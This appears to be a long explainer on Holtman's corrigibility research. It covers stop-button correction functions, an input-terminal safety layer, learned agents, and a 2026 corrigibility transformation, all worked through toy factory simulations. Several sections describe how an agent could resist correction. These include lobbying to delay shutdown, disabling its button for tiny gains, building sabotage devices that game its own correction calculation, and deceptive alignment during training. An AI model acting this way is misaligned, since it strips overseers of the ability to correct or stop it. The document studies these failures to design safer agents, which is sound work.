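The builders have to guard both the button and the computer. The correction function removes one reason for the agent to interfere with the button, the change in reward that a press causes, but leaves any other reason in place. If the world violates constraint C3, the agent can also gain by manipulating the calculation of its own correction.

### A tenth of a car

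The corrected agent will press or disable the button for a gain of a tenth of a car. Holtman's 15-step traces show the results. `P` marks the agent pressing the button and `D` marks it disabling the button permanently. Either action multiplies petrol production in step 3 by the factor in the left column.

| Production factor | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.99 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeee` |
| 1.00 | Any of the three traces in this table |
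| 1.01 or 1.02 | `ppP#eeeeeeeeeeee` or `ppDpppppppppppp` |

In the endless factory, a normal step of petrol production is worth 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200. With a factor of 1.01, pressing or disabling the button is worth 20.2 + 0.9 × 200 = 200.2. The correction makes the next state worth 200 whether the button is up, down or broken, so the extra 0.2 makes either action worth more than a normal step.

The agent has no preference between pressing the button and disabling it. Pressing it loses people three steps of petrol production that they still wanted, while disabling it makes the factory build petrol cars in all nine of the steps in which they wanted electric ones. The penalty g_c prevents neither, because the electric line still works and an R_S agent could earn as much with it as before.

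A gain from disabling the button could arise by accident. If the button's sensor shared a power supply with the assembly line, cutting off the sensor might leave slightly more power for building cars. An attacker could also create such a gain on purpose. Holtman warns that a particularly smart attacker might find conditions that trigger these incentives, but he does not explore specific attacks. The simplest would be to offer the agent a bribe of slightly more than one petrol car, if disabling the button loses it one. The Cat had to offer more than four cars before the agent gave up its correction function.

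Holtman thinks that, for most agents, an attack that leads the agent to silently disable the button is more dangerous than one that leads it to press the button. He therefore recommends making the button as hard as possible to disable.

### Permission that runs out

His example replaces the physical button with a stream of messages. A remote operations center run by people regularly sends the agent a new message that permits it to keep using R_N. The center signs each message with a private key, a secret number the agent doesn't know. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. A process in the agent's computing core checks the messages and treats their absence as a press of the stop button. To stop petrol production, people tell the center to stop sending messages.

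The checking process helps decide which line of the reward function applies, so the agent protects it along with that function. To disable this button, the agent would have to build a fake center that sends valid messages, which requires the key. It could try to break the encryption, which is possible in theory but would take a great deal of resources, or attack the real center and steal the key. Holtman would make theft resource-intensive too, with a combination of physical, computer and institutional security.

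The messages make the button hard to disable, but anything that interrupts them, such as a cut antenna cable or a power failure at the center, counts as a press. An agent that gained from a press could therefore cut its own cable. Counting any interruption as a press is consistent with how Holtman defines the button. In a forum discussion, he explained that his agent's model of the world does not distinguish between people pressing the button and a rock falling on it, and that a press is supposed to stop the agent whatever the cause.

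As an extra layer of protection, Holtman suggests adding a rule to R_N that reduces the agent's reward as soon as any object enters a safety zone around the computing core and the hardware that receives the messages. He concedes that the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition. For example, a radio jammer outside the zone could block the messages.

All these measures penalize tampering, but they don't give the agent a reason to value a working button. If disabling the button loses the agent 50 cars, it will still disable the button if doing so also gains it 51.

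### The arm that presses after a loss

In Holtman's version of the gamble with the button-pressing arm, the factory runs for ten steps, nobody can lobby, and the people press the button after step 6. In step 3, the agent may build the arm and then gamble. If it wins, it gets 20 petrol cars instead of the usual ten. If it loses, it gets none and the arm presses the button. Holtman compared three agents:

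| Chance of winning | Baseline agent | Agent with the 2015 term | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 0.4 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 0.5 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The baseline agent is cautious because a loss brings the press forward by three steps. It would then earn 10 instead of 20 in each of those steps, which lowers its value in step 3 by about 24.4. It needs about a 69% chance of winning to make up for that risk.

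The agent with the 2015 term gambles at any of these odds, because its compensation leaves it about as well off after a loss as after a win.

An agent with the full design ignores the arm and compares only the value of the cars, which is 40 times the probability of winning if it gambles and 20 if it doesn't.

With a 60% chance, the full design gains 4 on average in step 3. The baseline agent also counts the petrol production lost through an early press, so it expects to lose about 5.8 from the same gamble. It therefore leaves the button alone, even though it would lobby against the people at any opportunity. The corrected agent builds a machine to press the button.

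Holtman's remedy, an arm that uses resources, assumes that the agent can take the same gamble without the arm. With a 60% chance of winning, the gamble alone is worth 24 in that step. If the arm uses up one petrol car, the gamble with the arm is worth 22, so the agent gambles without it. But if the other party to the bet insists on the arm, the agent compares 22 with the 20 it gets from normal production, and it builds the arm. The arm would have to use up more than two cars to deter the agent.

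### A dispute over the penalty

A reader who had skimmed part of Holtman's paper argued in an online forum that the full design gives the agent an incentive to have its button pressed. On this reading, g_c raises the reward for staying shut down after a press, but the correction function does not include the increase. The agent would then gain whenever someone pressed the button, and with enough lobbying power it would make the press happen sooner. The reader concluded that the paper doesn't solve corrigibility.

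Holtman replied that g_c has a different purpose and creates no incentive to press the button. He argued that such an incentive would have shown up as lobbying in the run where the full design saves its electric line, and would have prevented him from completing his proof.

The reader's argument doesn't apply to g_c, which is a penalty before the press that the compensation in f_c already includes. The argument is sound for a design that adds a bonus after the press and leaves it out of the correction. In the endless factory, such a bonus of 50 would make the press worth 250, against 200 for carrying on.

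The proof is the stronger of Holtman's two reasons because it holds for any function in the slot g. The simulated run covers only one setting, with an lpower of 0.6. The agent loses a car with each lobbying step, so an incentive worth less than a car would not show up in the trace. An incentive was hidden this way at low lobbying power with the correction term that Holtman derived from the 2015 paper. In his reply, Holtman named `>`, the symbol for a later press, but an agent that wanted its button pressed would use `<`, and the trace contains neither symbol.

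### A machine that reads the button itself

Another reader proposed a simpler test, in which the agent's only choice, made at the start, is between two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, and the other makes petrol cars until someone presses the button, then switches to electric cars. The reader claimed that an agent with f_c alone would prefer the machine that ignores the button, rather than being indifferent between the two. The reader suspected, with less confidence, that the full design would do the same.

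For f_c alone, the reader is right, and this follows from Holtman's own theorem. Before a press, the agent acts as an R_N agent would, and an R_N agent wants petrol cars forever. Suppose each machine makes ten cars per step. At the press, the agent's value is what the machine will really earn under R_S, plus the compensation, minus the deduction:

| Machine | Real value under R_S | Compensation | Deduction | Value of the press |
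|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | −200 | 200 | −200 | 200 |
| Switches to electric cars | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The compensation for the switching machine is only 100 because the agent calculates it with the button already down. The imagined R_N agent owns a machine that has switched to electric cars and can't switch the machine back.

In Holtman's simulation, the same agent was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable second assembly line, because the stop signal had to come from the main agent, and the imagined R_N agent never sends it. A machine connected directly to the button stops in the imagined world too, and the agent counts this as a loss.

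The full design passes the reader's test because the agent chooses the switching machine. With the machine that ignores the button, an R_S agent could expect −200, which is below the threshold of 5, so the agent would lose 10,000 at every step forever. With the switching machine, it loses nothing from the press onward.

But g_c does not penalize an unstoppable second line that makes only four petrol cars per step. Suppose the agent adds a machine of that size to the normal factory. Carrying on after a press is worth 280 if the machine ignores the button and 200 if it stops. An agent with the full design therefore prefers the machine that ignores the button and would give up some cars to get it. This violates the fourth desideratum even though the example meets all three constraints.

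Designers could avoid the problem by sending every stop signal through the main agent, as in Holtman's simulation. But the machine would then keep running if the main agent broke down before passing the signal on.

### Virtual self-sabotage

The remaining loophole lies in the calculation of f_c. Holtman's proof needs C3, the condition that the world does not respond to the agent's reward function. He asked whether an agent could make C3 false by its own action and gain by doing so, and it can.

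The agent builds a device with a sensor that reads the reward function stored in the agent's computing core. If the sensor finds R_S, the device slows or stops electric car production. The device never acts on the real agent, which still stores the full function R after the press. But one of the imagined agents in f_c does store R_S, so in the real agent's calculation, the device goes off and ruins the imagined agent's factory.

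In the endless factory, a device that stops electric production completely changes the numbers as follows:

| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Value of carrying on as an imagined R_N agent | 200 | 200 |
| Value of an imagined R_S agent | 100 | 0 |
| Correction f_c | 100 | 200 |
| What the real agent earns under R_S | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the press | 200 | 300 |

Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage, since the damage occurs only in the imagined world. The agent loses 20 by pausing production for one step to build the device, and it gains 100 when the button is pressed. Even if the press is 15 steps away, that gain is worth 20.6 now, so the agent still gains more than it loses by building the device.

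The agent now wants an early press. Suppose that the device exists, that the people will press the button after two more steps, and that one lobbying action can bring the press forward by one step. The agent compares two plans:

- Build ten petrol cars in both steps: 20 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 300 = 281
- Lobby now for an earlier press: 18 + 0.9 × 300 = 288

The penalty g_c slightly limits the sabotage. A device that stopped electric production completely would push the value of an imagined R_S agent below 5 and trigger the penalty. But a device that cut production from ten electric cars per step to one would leave that value at 10, so the full design would incur no penalty, and the button press would be worth 100 + 200 − 10 = 290.

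Holtman simulated the full design with the option to build such a device in step 3, marked `S`, at the expense of that step's production:

| lpower | Action trace |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | `ppS<<#eeeeeeeeee` |
| 0.7 | `<<S<#eeeeeeeeeee` |
| 0.8 | `<<S<#eeeeeeeeeee` |
| 1.0 | `p<S<#eeeeeeeeeee` |
| 1.5 | `<<S#eeeeeeeeeeee` |

The agent builds the device in every run and causes the button to be pressed one to three steps earlier. At most settings, it starts to lobby before the device exists because it already plans to build it. After the press, it produces electric cars at the full rate, so the device never interferes with real production.

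The device is still in the factory. If the owners later replaced the agent with a simpler one that stored only R_S, the sensor would find R_S and the device would actually sabotage production.

### Hiding the reward function from the sensor

Holtman first considers making the device impossible, or at least very expensive, to build. After a button press, an agent with R and an agent with R_S act identically, so a device can only tell them apart by measuring what happens inside the computing core. Holtman would therefore shield the core and place generators of electromagnetic, acoustic and gravitational noise outside the shielding. Penalty terms in the reward function would define a safety zone around the whole setup. Unless someone discovers new physics, no device outside the zone could then distinguish the two functions with reasonable certainty.

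The shielding doesn't have to be perfect. A device that goes off by mistake on the real agent reduces its actual earnings, so the agent gains only from the difference between the two cases. If the device goes off with probability q_S when the core stores R_S and with probability q_R when it stores R, the press in the endless factory is worth

200 + 100 × (q_S − q_R)

If the noise reduces the difference between the two probabilities to one in a million, the agent gains 0.0001 from the device, which is less than the value of one petrol car. The device would make up for a full step of lost production only if the two probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points.

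This argument assumes that the agent understands physics correctly. A less capable agent might wrongly believe that some detector could see through the shielding. The agent calculates its correction with its own model of the world, so as long as it believes that the detector would go off on an R_S agent, it expects the press to be worth 300, and it builds the detector and lobbies.

Better shielding can't correct a mistake in the agent's model, and Holtman found this remedy unsatisfying in theory and in practice. He preferred to change the imagined world, since the sabotage happens only there.

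### Imagined agents that keep R in memory

The original f_c puts R_S into the imagined agent's memory, and the device detects the change. Holtman's improved correction function, f_cT, leaves R in memory and changes only how the imagined agent uses it. He defines two translation rules:

- TN: if the memory contains R, act to maximize R′_N. If it contains any other function, maximize that function.
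- TS: if the memory contains R, act to maximize R_S. If it contains any other function, maximize that function.

The new correction is

f_cT(r x) = V^TN(R′_N, r x) − V^TS(R_S, r x)

V^TN and V^TS are the expected values for agents following these rules, scored by R′_N and R_S. The subtraction is the same as before, but the state r x now appears unchanged in both terms. The translation rules are outside the simulated world, like the reward function of a Platonic agent, so no sensor inside that world can detect them.

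In the endless factory, the imagined TS agent builds electric cars while its memory still contains R, so the sabotage device reads R and does nothing. The imagined agent earns 100 and the correction is 100, so the press is worth 200 with or without the device. The agent would only lose a step of production by building the device. A false belief about detectors no longer matters, because even a perfect detector would find R.

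The new function also handles the auditor who reads the memory of every factory agent. With f_cT, both imagined agents pass the audit, and the correction is 100 again.

The proof for f_cT needs one constraint, CC1, in place of C1, C2 and C3. CC1 requires that three agents with R in memory always choose actions that leave the stored function unchanged: the real agent, the imagined agent that follows TN, and the imagined agent that follows TS. The earlier proof needed C3 to replace the probabilities that a real agent faces with those that an R_S agent faces. In the new proof, every probability already refers to an agent with R in memory, so C3 is unnecessary. C2 is also unnecessary because the reward functions always read the same stored R.

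The theorem becomes harder to interpret because it now compares the full design with a hybrid that stores R but pursues R_S, instead of with an ordinary agent whose reward function is R_S. Nobody would want to build the hybrid for its own sake. In a world that also meets C2 and C3, the hybrid acts exactly like the ordinary R_S agent, so the new theorem covers the old cases too.

Holtman supports f_cT with a proof but shows no simulations of it. He writes out the steps for the agent's behavior after the button press but omits those for its behavior before the press, which rule out lobbying, because they resemble the earlier proof.

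Holtman describes the result, in computer security terms, as an agent with a smaller attack surface. The Weasel still defeats it, because CC1 fails wherever something can change the stored function against the agent's will. Holtman writes that the agent's behavior in such worlds is not well understood. The button still needs physical protection, because the improved agent, too, would press it to gain a tenth of a car.

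f_cT also doesn't help when people react to what the agent does instead of what it stores. If they wreck the petrol machinery of any agent that ignores the button press, the imagined TN agent loses its machinery too, so the real agent still has a reason to delay the press.

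## Accepting new goals through an input terminal

A stop button lets people correct the agent only once, and they have to decide what the correction will do before they start the agent. After someone presses the button, the agent protects R_S just as any utility maximizer protects its goal. In 2020, Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal, through which authorized people can send the agent a new reward function at any time.

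With a terminal, designers no longer need to define a safe shutdown in advance. If an agent is halfway through a construction job, people can inspect the site and then send a function that rewards the agent for lowering the load, bracing the walls and switching itself off, in that order. If a helper that the agent built has become harmful, the new function can refer to that helper directly. Holtman expects such instructions to be hard to write, but easier than a general definition of safe shutdown. But a power failure leaves no time for an upload, so the agent's current function must already include an emergency shutdown, and people have to update that part as the agent rebuilds its factory.

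### A reward function that refers to another

The agent has two reward functions. The payload reward function contains the current goal, and people send it through the terminal. The container reward function is built into the agent's computing core and should never change. At every step, the container reward function looks up the current payload and uses it to score that step.

If the container did nothing else, the agent would gain by manipulating people into sending a payload with enormous rewards. Holtman considered penalizing manipulation, but such rewards would give the agent a strong motive to find loopholes, so he added a balancing term instead.

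The state of the world now has three parts, written i p x. The signal i is the current payload, p is the payload from one step earlier, and x is everything else, including the physical terminal and the minds of the people who use it. The container function R_sl, where "sl" stands for safety layer, is:

- R_sl(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′), if i = p
- R_sl(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx), if i ≠ p

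V_p(ipx) is the value an agent could expect from this state if p were its permanent reward function and it ignored the terminal. V_i(ipx) is the same for i. When i equals p, the two values cancel, so the second line alone would be enough.

The balancing term has the same form as f_c, but the agent receives it at every update. The petrol payload, R_P, and the electric payload, R_E, score cars as R_N and R_S did, respectively. In the endless factory, an update from R_P to R_E brings a correction of 100, as the button press did. If people later change their minds and send R_P again, the term is 100 − 200 = −100. The state is then worth 20 − 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 100, which is what the agent expected from electric cars. The agent therefore has no reason to resist the second change, whereas the 2019 agent would have resisted a change away from R_S.

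The correction term also removes the gain from an enormous payload. If the new function were worth 1,000,000 to a petrol agent, the term would be 200 − 1,000,000, and the total would still be 200. A payload with infinite rewards would make the term undefined. The proof excludes this case by requiring bounded rewards, so the builders have to make the terminal reject payloads with unbounded rewards.

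Holtman illustrates the balance with a factory that runs for three steps. With gamma at 0.9, the discounted rewards are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 54.2 |
| Update to R_E after step 1 | 20 | 9 + 34.2 − 17.1 = 26.1 | 8.1 | 54.2 |

In step 2 of the second run, the agent earns 9 for electric cars. It also receives the 34.2 it would have earned from petrol cars in the last two steps, minus the 17.1 it will earn from electric ones.

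### Two safety properties

Holtman proves two properties. The first, S1, describes what the agent does in every state:

π_sl(ipx) = π_i(ipx)

The agent with the safety layer takes the same action as an agent whose permanent reward function is the current payload. After an update, this holds for the new payload.

S1 has one condition, that p′ must equal i, so that the terminal always passes on the previous payload correctly. We call this the memory condition. (The paper labels it C1, but it is unrelated to the C1 of 2019.) If a faulty terminal copied the new payload into both signals, the container function would never find a difference between i and p, so the agent would never receive the balancing term and would lobby like the baseline agent.

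The proof uses a second equation, V_sl(ipx) = V_p(ipx), which means that in any state the agent expects the same value as it would if the previous payload, p, were its permanent goal. If this holds for agents with n steps left, an agent with n + 1 steps left assigns its next state the value V_p′. By the memory condition this is V_i, whatever people upload next. The balancing term depends only on the present state, so it adds the same amount to the score of every action. The agent therefore chooses as it would if i were its permanent goal.

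The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. Holtman defines this precisely by comparing two worlds that differ only in how the signals arise. For example, engineers might choose the uploads in one world, while a random number generator chooses them in the other. S2 requires the agent to take the same action in both worlds whenever it is in the same state.

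This needs a shielding condition as well as the memory condition. The signals i and p may affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. By S1, the agent acts like a permanent i-agent, whose rewards depend only on x and x′. Under the shielding condition, the probabilities of x′ don't depend on the signals either. The probabilities of the possible uploads sum to 1, so they drop out of the calculation, which gives the same answer in both worlds.

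Under S2, the agent also has no reason to keep an intruder away from the terminal, so people have to provide the locks and passwords that ensure updates are authorized.

These proofs are much shorter than the 2019 proof. In 2019, the reward function was part of the world, V took two reward functions, and the theorem needed three constraints. The 2020 container function is outside the world, so each V is the ordinary value function of a Markov decision process. S1 also needs no counterpart of C3, because both imagined agents start from the state as it is, with the new payload already in the signal, much as both imagined agents in f_cT have R in memory.

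The 2020 work has shorter proofs but, as Holtman acknowledges, does not treat utility preservation mathematically. Nothing in the new model can damage the container function, so the model can't represent the Weasel or the Cat. Holtman relies on the 2019 paper for the claim that a real agent would protect its container.

### The factory with a terminal

The first simulation reuses the 25-step car factory, but people now send R_E through the terminal after step 6, and the agent can lobby only for a delay. Holtman ran both agents at eight levels of lobbying power, from 0.0 to 5.0. As with the stop button, the baseline agent, which has no balancing term, lobbies at every level above zero, and the agent with the safety layer never does.

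Holtman calls an agent perfectly safe in this world if it never lobbies, but warns that the world itself may still be unsafe. If the people changed their minds again and uploaded R_P, the agent would not try to stop them and would go back to petrol cars, even if this raised the risk of runaway global warming.

### Bureaucratic blindness

Under S1, the agent plans as if its payload will never change, even when it can predict exactly when the next update will come. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares the agent to civil servants who grant subsidies for solar panels. They may know that the government is about to end the program because the grants don't work, but they process applications under the old rules until the change takes effect. Companies do something similar when they declare cancellation out of scope in a project's list of risks. The project team then plans as if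 the project will continue, and doesn't lobby upper management to keep it going.

In another simulation, the agent could stop production for one step to expand its petrol line from 10 to 16 cars per step. Each run offered the investment at a single step between 3 and 8. A baseline agent with an lpower of 0.2 invested at steps 3, 4 and 5, but not later, because it could not make up the lost production before the update. With an lpower of 0.5 it invested at every step offered, since it could delay the update for longer. The agent with the safety layer invested at steps 3 to 6, as the 2019 agent did.

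Like the 2019 agent, this one also neglects its electric line, and the remedy is again the penalty g_c. The penalty is now part of the payload, so people can adjust it through the terminal. Holtman also generalizes it, because people may one day want something other than cars:

R_PF(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σ C_k( V_k(R_k R_k x) )

The sum runs over a list of payloads R_k that people might want to send later, such as one for paperclips. V_k is the value that an agent with the permanent goal R_k could expect if it took over now, and C_k turns that value into a penalty. A factory agent with a paperclip entry on its list would lose reward if it scrapped every machine that could bend wire. The penalties protect only the abilities that somebody thought to list, and each new payload needs its own penalties because uploading it replaces the old ones.

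Holtman links this to attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner and two colleagues published in 2020. It also bases the agent's penalty on the values it could achieve under a set of other reward functions, which the designers may choose at random. Turner's team wanted to keep an agent with a badly specified goal from doing irreversible damage to its surroundings, whereas Holtman wants to keep the agent's own sensors and actuators flexible enough for a new goal. Turner's team tested their method on learning agents in small grid worlds, while Holtman's simulated agents know everything from the start.

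### Lobbying for other reasons

The indifference in S2 covers only i and p, which Holtman explains are the digital copies of the signals inside the computing core. The physical terminal and the people who walk up to it belong to x, and the agent may have strong preferences about x. It might, for example, take the terminal apart for spare parts.

In his second toy world, the same gap leads to manipulation. People attack and disable the petrol line of any agent that keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the update. The real agent switches at once, but the imagined agent behind V_p ignores the terminal and loses its petrol line.

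In the endless factory, the imagined agent would build petrol cars for three steps and electric cars from then on. Its value is 20 + 18 + 16.2 + 0.729 × 100 = 127.1, instead of 200. The update is therefore worth only 127.1 to the real agent, and a delay becomes attractive. Suppose the update is due after the current step, an lpower of 1 lets the agent delay it by one step, and the imagined agent has no way to delay the attack:

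- Build ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × 127.1 = 134.4
- Build nine and lobby: 18 + 0.9 × (20 + 0.9 × 127.1) = 139.0

In Holtman's simulation, lobbying after the update delays the attack too. The step counts below come from working out the best plan on the assumption that each lobbying action delays whatever the people would do next by lpower steps. They fit the pattern of his traces:

| lpower | Real agent's lobbying steps | Update comes after step | Attack on the imagined agent comes after step |
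|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 6 | 25 |

The real agent also doesn't lobby at an lpower of 2.0 or 5.0.

By S1, the real agent acts like a permanent petrol agent until the update arrives. A petrol agent wants to postpone the attack, and it prefers to lobby late because discounting makes later losses smaller. At an lpower of 0.3, it can do all the worthwhile lobbying between the update and the attack. At 0.4, lobbying only after the update would delay the attack until after step 11, while also lobbying in the four steps before the update delays it until after step 13. Discounted to the start of the run, the two extra steps of petrol production are worth 6.0 and the extra lobbying loses 4.9, so the petrol agent starts early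 and the real agent does the same. At an lpower of 1, lobbying after the update is enough to hold off the attack until the factory closes, so neither agent lobbies before the update.

Holtman calls this "lobbying for other reasons" and says that the agent provably satisfies all six desiderata. The balancing term cancels any loss from the change of goal, and the fifth desideratum requires the agent to act like a petrol agent until the update. This petrol agent has its own reason for delay. But people who wanted electric cars after step 6 have to wait until after step 13 at an lpower of 0.7. The second desideratum rules out an incentive to prevent the press, and most readers would probably say that the agent fails it. The example therefore suggests that the desiderata are too weak.

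Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying stops at high lpower, since this suggests that the layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. This result depends on people remaining open to lobbying after the agent has apparently ignored them. If they stopped listening then, as in the endless factory above, the gain from lobbying before the update would grow with the agent's power, from 4.6 at an lpower of 1 to about 25 at an lpower of 5.

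In the discussion below Holtman's forum post about the paper, a reader raised the same problem by comparing the agent to a robot that learns that standing still is safe. The robot's predictions about safe situations will include confused people trying to repair it. Similarly, if an agent plans as if the terminal does nothing, it will predict that people who use the terminal will see no effect and try to fix the agent, so it has a reason to avoid situations in which people use the terminal. Holtman replied that this was the leftover incentive from his second toy world, and that it has nothing to do with machine learning because it also appears in agents that have nothing left to learn.

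Holtman accepts the limitation mainly because he sees no way to measure unwanted manipulation directly. Designers could use cameras to detect when one of the agent's robots restrains a person on the way to the terminal, and penalize the agent for it, but they can't build a sensor that recognizes every form of manipulation. The safety layer needs only signals that are easy to supply. Holtman expects that better balancing terms exist, and guesses that designers will first have to add specific features to the agent's environment and then write a term that uses them.

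## Does the guarantee survive when the agent is learned?

The agents in Holtman's simulations know from the first step how their factory works, and they take their goals from an explicit formula. Current AI systems acquire most of their behavior in training, which produces a neural network whose goals, if it has any, are not written down. If designers keep the formula and train only the agent's predictions, the theorems still hold in a weaker sense. But if they train a network on rewards computed from the formula, they can no longer use the theorems to predict what it will do.

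### Learning the predictions

In a July 2020 paper, Holtman listed machine learning among the open questions for S1, the property that the agent with the input terminal always acts like an agent whose current payload is permanent. The same paper presents a design that wraps the safety layer around a known learning system or a possible future one at the level of AGI. He claims that the resulting agent satisfies the provable safety properties from the moment it is first switched on.

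This holds because he proves S1 for every possible set of transition probabilities, including wrong ones. An agent that plans with a wrong model behaves as if it were in a world where that model is correct, and the theorem covers that world too. Suppose the agent in the endless factory believes that the electric line builds five cars per step, when it builds ten. It then values electric production at 50 instead of 100. The balancing term rises from 100 to 150, so the agent expects 5 + 150 + 0.9 × 50 = 200 after the update. It expects the same without one, so it has no reason to lobby, however little it has learned.

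The theorem then applies to the world as the agent predicts it. An agent that hasn't yet learned how its advertising sways the people at the terminal may accidentally delay them. Designers would also have to build the memory condition into the learned model, because a network could learn to predict that the terminal sometimes garbles the previous payload.

The errors cancel only if the agent uses the same predictions for its plans and for the balancing term. Suppose one network makes the plans and a second network underestimates the balancing term. With an lpower of 1, the agent starts to lobby for a delay once the shortfall exceeds about 22, or 11% of the 200 it should expect. With an lpower of 5, a shortfall of 5.4 is enough, because one lobbying step postpones the loss by five steps. A more influential agent therefore needs a more accurate balancing term.

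Another difficulty with the 2019 design is that, to calculate f_c, the agent must predict what would happen if its memory held only R_S. The real agent never stores R_S alone, so it has no experience of this case. A learned model may therefore get it wrong in a way that breaks C3, the condition that the world does not react to the stored function. The improved function f_cT avoids this problem because calculating it requires predictions only for agents with R in memory.

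In 2019 Holtman also considered learning agents whose reward function encourages them to accept corrective feedback from people. Such an agent can change its behavior without anyone editing its reward function, but it gains if it can manipulate people into giving feedback that removes obstacles to a higher score. The danger is greatest when feedback can change the agent's willingness to accept more feedback. In the 2019 forum discussion of his paper, he gave the extreme example of an agent that finds human preferences much easier to model once it has made everyone addicted to some drug. He proposed the stop button as an independent emergency safeguard for such agents.

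### Training on the corrected reward

The hardest questions in that discussion came from someone who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. Training searches for a model that scores well on some objective. The model it finds may itself be an optimizer, which searches for actions that serve its own goal, and that goal may differ from the training objective. Such a model could behave well during training to avoid being changed, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

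The critic first took Holtman's agent for a Platonic one, whose goal refers only to abstract mathematical objects. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, cannot separate such a goal from one that refers to the real world. After Holtman explained that his agent knows its goal can change and relies on f_c, the critic compared the method to penalties on an agent's impact. Such a penalty must not miss anything, someone must decide how much performance to give up for it, and the trained model must learn to obey it in every situation, which the critic considered the hardest of the three.

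Holtman agreed that it would be an extraordinarily strong assumption that training preserves indifference exactly. He still expected training for corrigibility to help somewhat, since a model that scores well for corrigible behavior in training is more likely to be corrigible. But he preferred to train the agent first and then add the correction layer to the finished software. His construction can start from a very complex and opaque R_N, because the layer only needs to evaluate R_N.

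A neural network may contain no reward function that anyone could wrap this way. Holtman argued from general theories of computation that a suitable transformation exists, but conceded that it might be hard to apply or slow the agent down too much, and that he did not know how to carry it out for a neural network. He thought a model that visibly searches through outcomes and scores each one numerically might be the easiest to convert. He therefore questioned whether designers should try to keep training from producing optimizers, and suggested that they might do better to aim for optimizers that fit a known architecture.

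The critic saw three ways for this plan to fail:

- **Opacity.** The model might be too opaque for anyone to add the layer, unless the designers had deliberately trained it to be transparent.
- **Danger during training.** Without the layer, the model might act dangerously before training ends.
- **Disabling.** The model might work out how to switch the layer off.

The critic added that designers who can train for transparency might as well train for corrigibility at the same time, since a corrigible model could then help make itself more transparent. Holtman agreed for certain kinds of training. He had been thinking of a process that runs many candidates in a virtual environment and keeps the best, and he accepted that training in the real world needs further safety measures. On disabling, he answered that the layer also gives the agent a reason to preserve it. That answer assumes the layer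 governs the network's choices, so it doesn't help with a network that is too opaque to convert.

If the layer did work, it would remove one motive for deception. A deceptively aligned model must study what its trainers want to be able to satisfy them. Holtman pointed out that an agent with a working stop button gains nothing from understanding why people might press it. The agent would not look into rumors of a planned press unless R_N gave it a reason to.

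### The case for short-sighted agents

The critic would rather have made the agent myopic, so that it cared only about its reward in the current episode. Even an agent indifferent to its button can influence people in other ways to get a higher reward, but a myopic agent would have no reason to do so for the sake of later episodes. The critic admitted that nobody knew how to produce myopic agents reliably.

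Holtman replied that not all influence is harmful. An agent that starts a hobby club for engine builders also influences people, and the button exists so that people can stop harmful influence once they notice it. He thought myopia was useful in the short term, but worried that an agent unable to consider the long-term effects of its actions would be unsafe in many settings.

He also asked how designers could ensure that a myopic agent's successors would be exactly as myopic, which he called the problem of preserving ignorance. His kind of stop button changes the agent's goals but not its perception or reasoning, so it can also work for successors that foresee everything. He admitted that his approach still had problems with successors, but he had found them more tractable.

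### Rewarding each action as if the agent could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a myopic agent a reward that already takes the long term into account. It bases the reward for each action on a forecast of how well the action would serve the original goal if the agent could refuse every update without penalty. As in Holtman's 2019 model, the agent's goal is part of the world. A goal counts as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same in a world where the goal was certain to survive every update sent through a designated channel. This is close to D5, the part of Holtman's theorem about the time before the button is pressed.

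The construction has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action a then comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses any update that arrives, and a₁, which accepts it.
2. Estimate Q(s, a₀), the total discounted reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action in state s, refuses updates and goes on pursuing that goal.
3. Set the discount factor to 0 and pay the agent Q(s, a₀) for either version, plus a small bonus δ if it chose to accept.

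For the parcel robot, whose owners will switch it off after the current step unless it jams the switch, a bonus of 0.5 gives these values:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels, refuse the shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Jam the switch, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the switch, accept | 9 | 9.5 |
| Sort parcels, accept the shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |

The robot can freely refuse to shut down, so it has no reason to jam the switch, even under its original goal. The transformed goal keeps this ranking of actions and adds the bonus for accepting shutdown, so the robot sorts its parcels and lets people switch it off.

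Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any original goal that places no value on the goal itself. The agent's reward depends only on a forecast in which it refuses updates. That forecast is the same whether or not updates would otherwise have changed the goal, so the agent ranks its actions the same way in both cases. The second part of the theorem assumes that an action's effects on the rest of the world don't depend on which goal the agent holds, a condition similar to C3. It shows that, up to the first update signal, the transformed agent earns as much under the original goal as an agent that has that goal. Under the same condition, no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better.

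Hudson also considers updates that interrupt an action halfway. An agent with f_c is indifferent to the change of goal but still counts the other effects of a press, so it might delay a press that would spoil a batch of half-built cars. The transformed agent wouldn't, because it receives its reward when the action begins. Hudson proves that, if the agent has enough different actions available, only goals that reward the choice of action and ignore the action's results can have this property.

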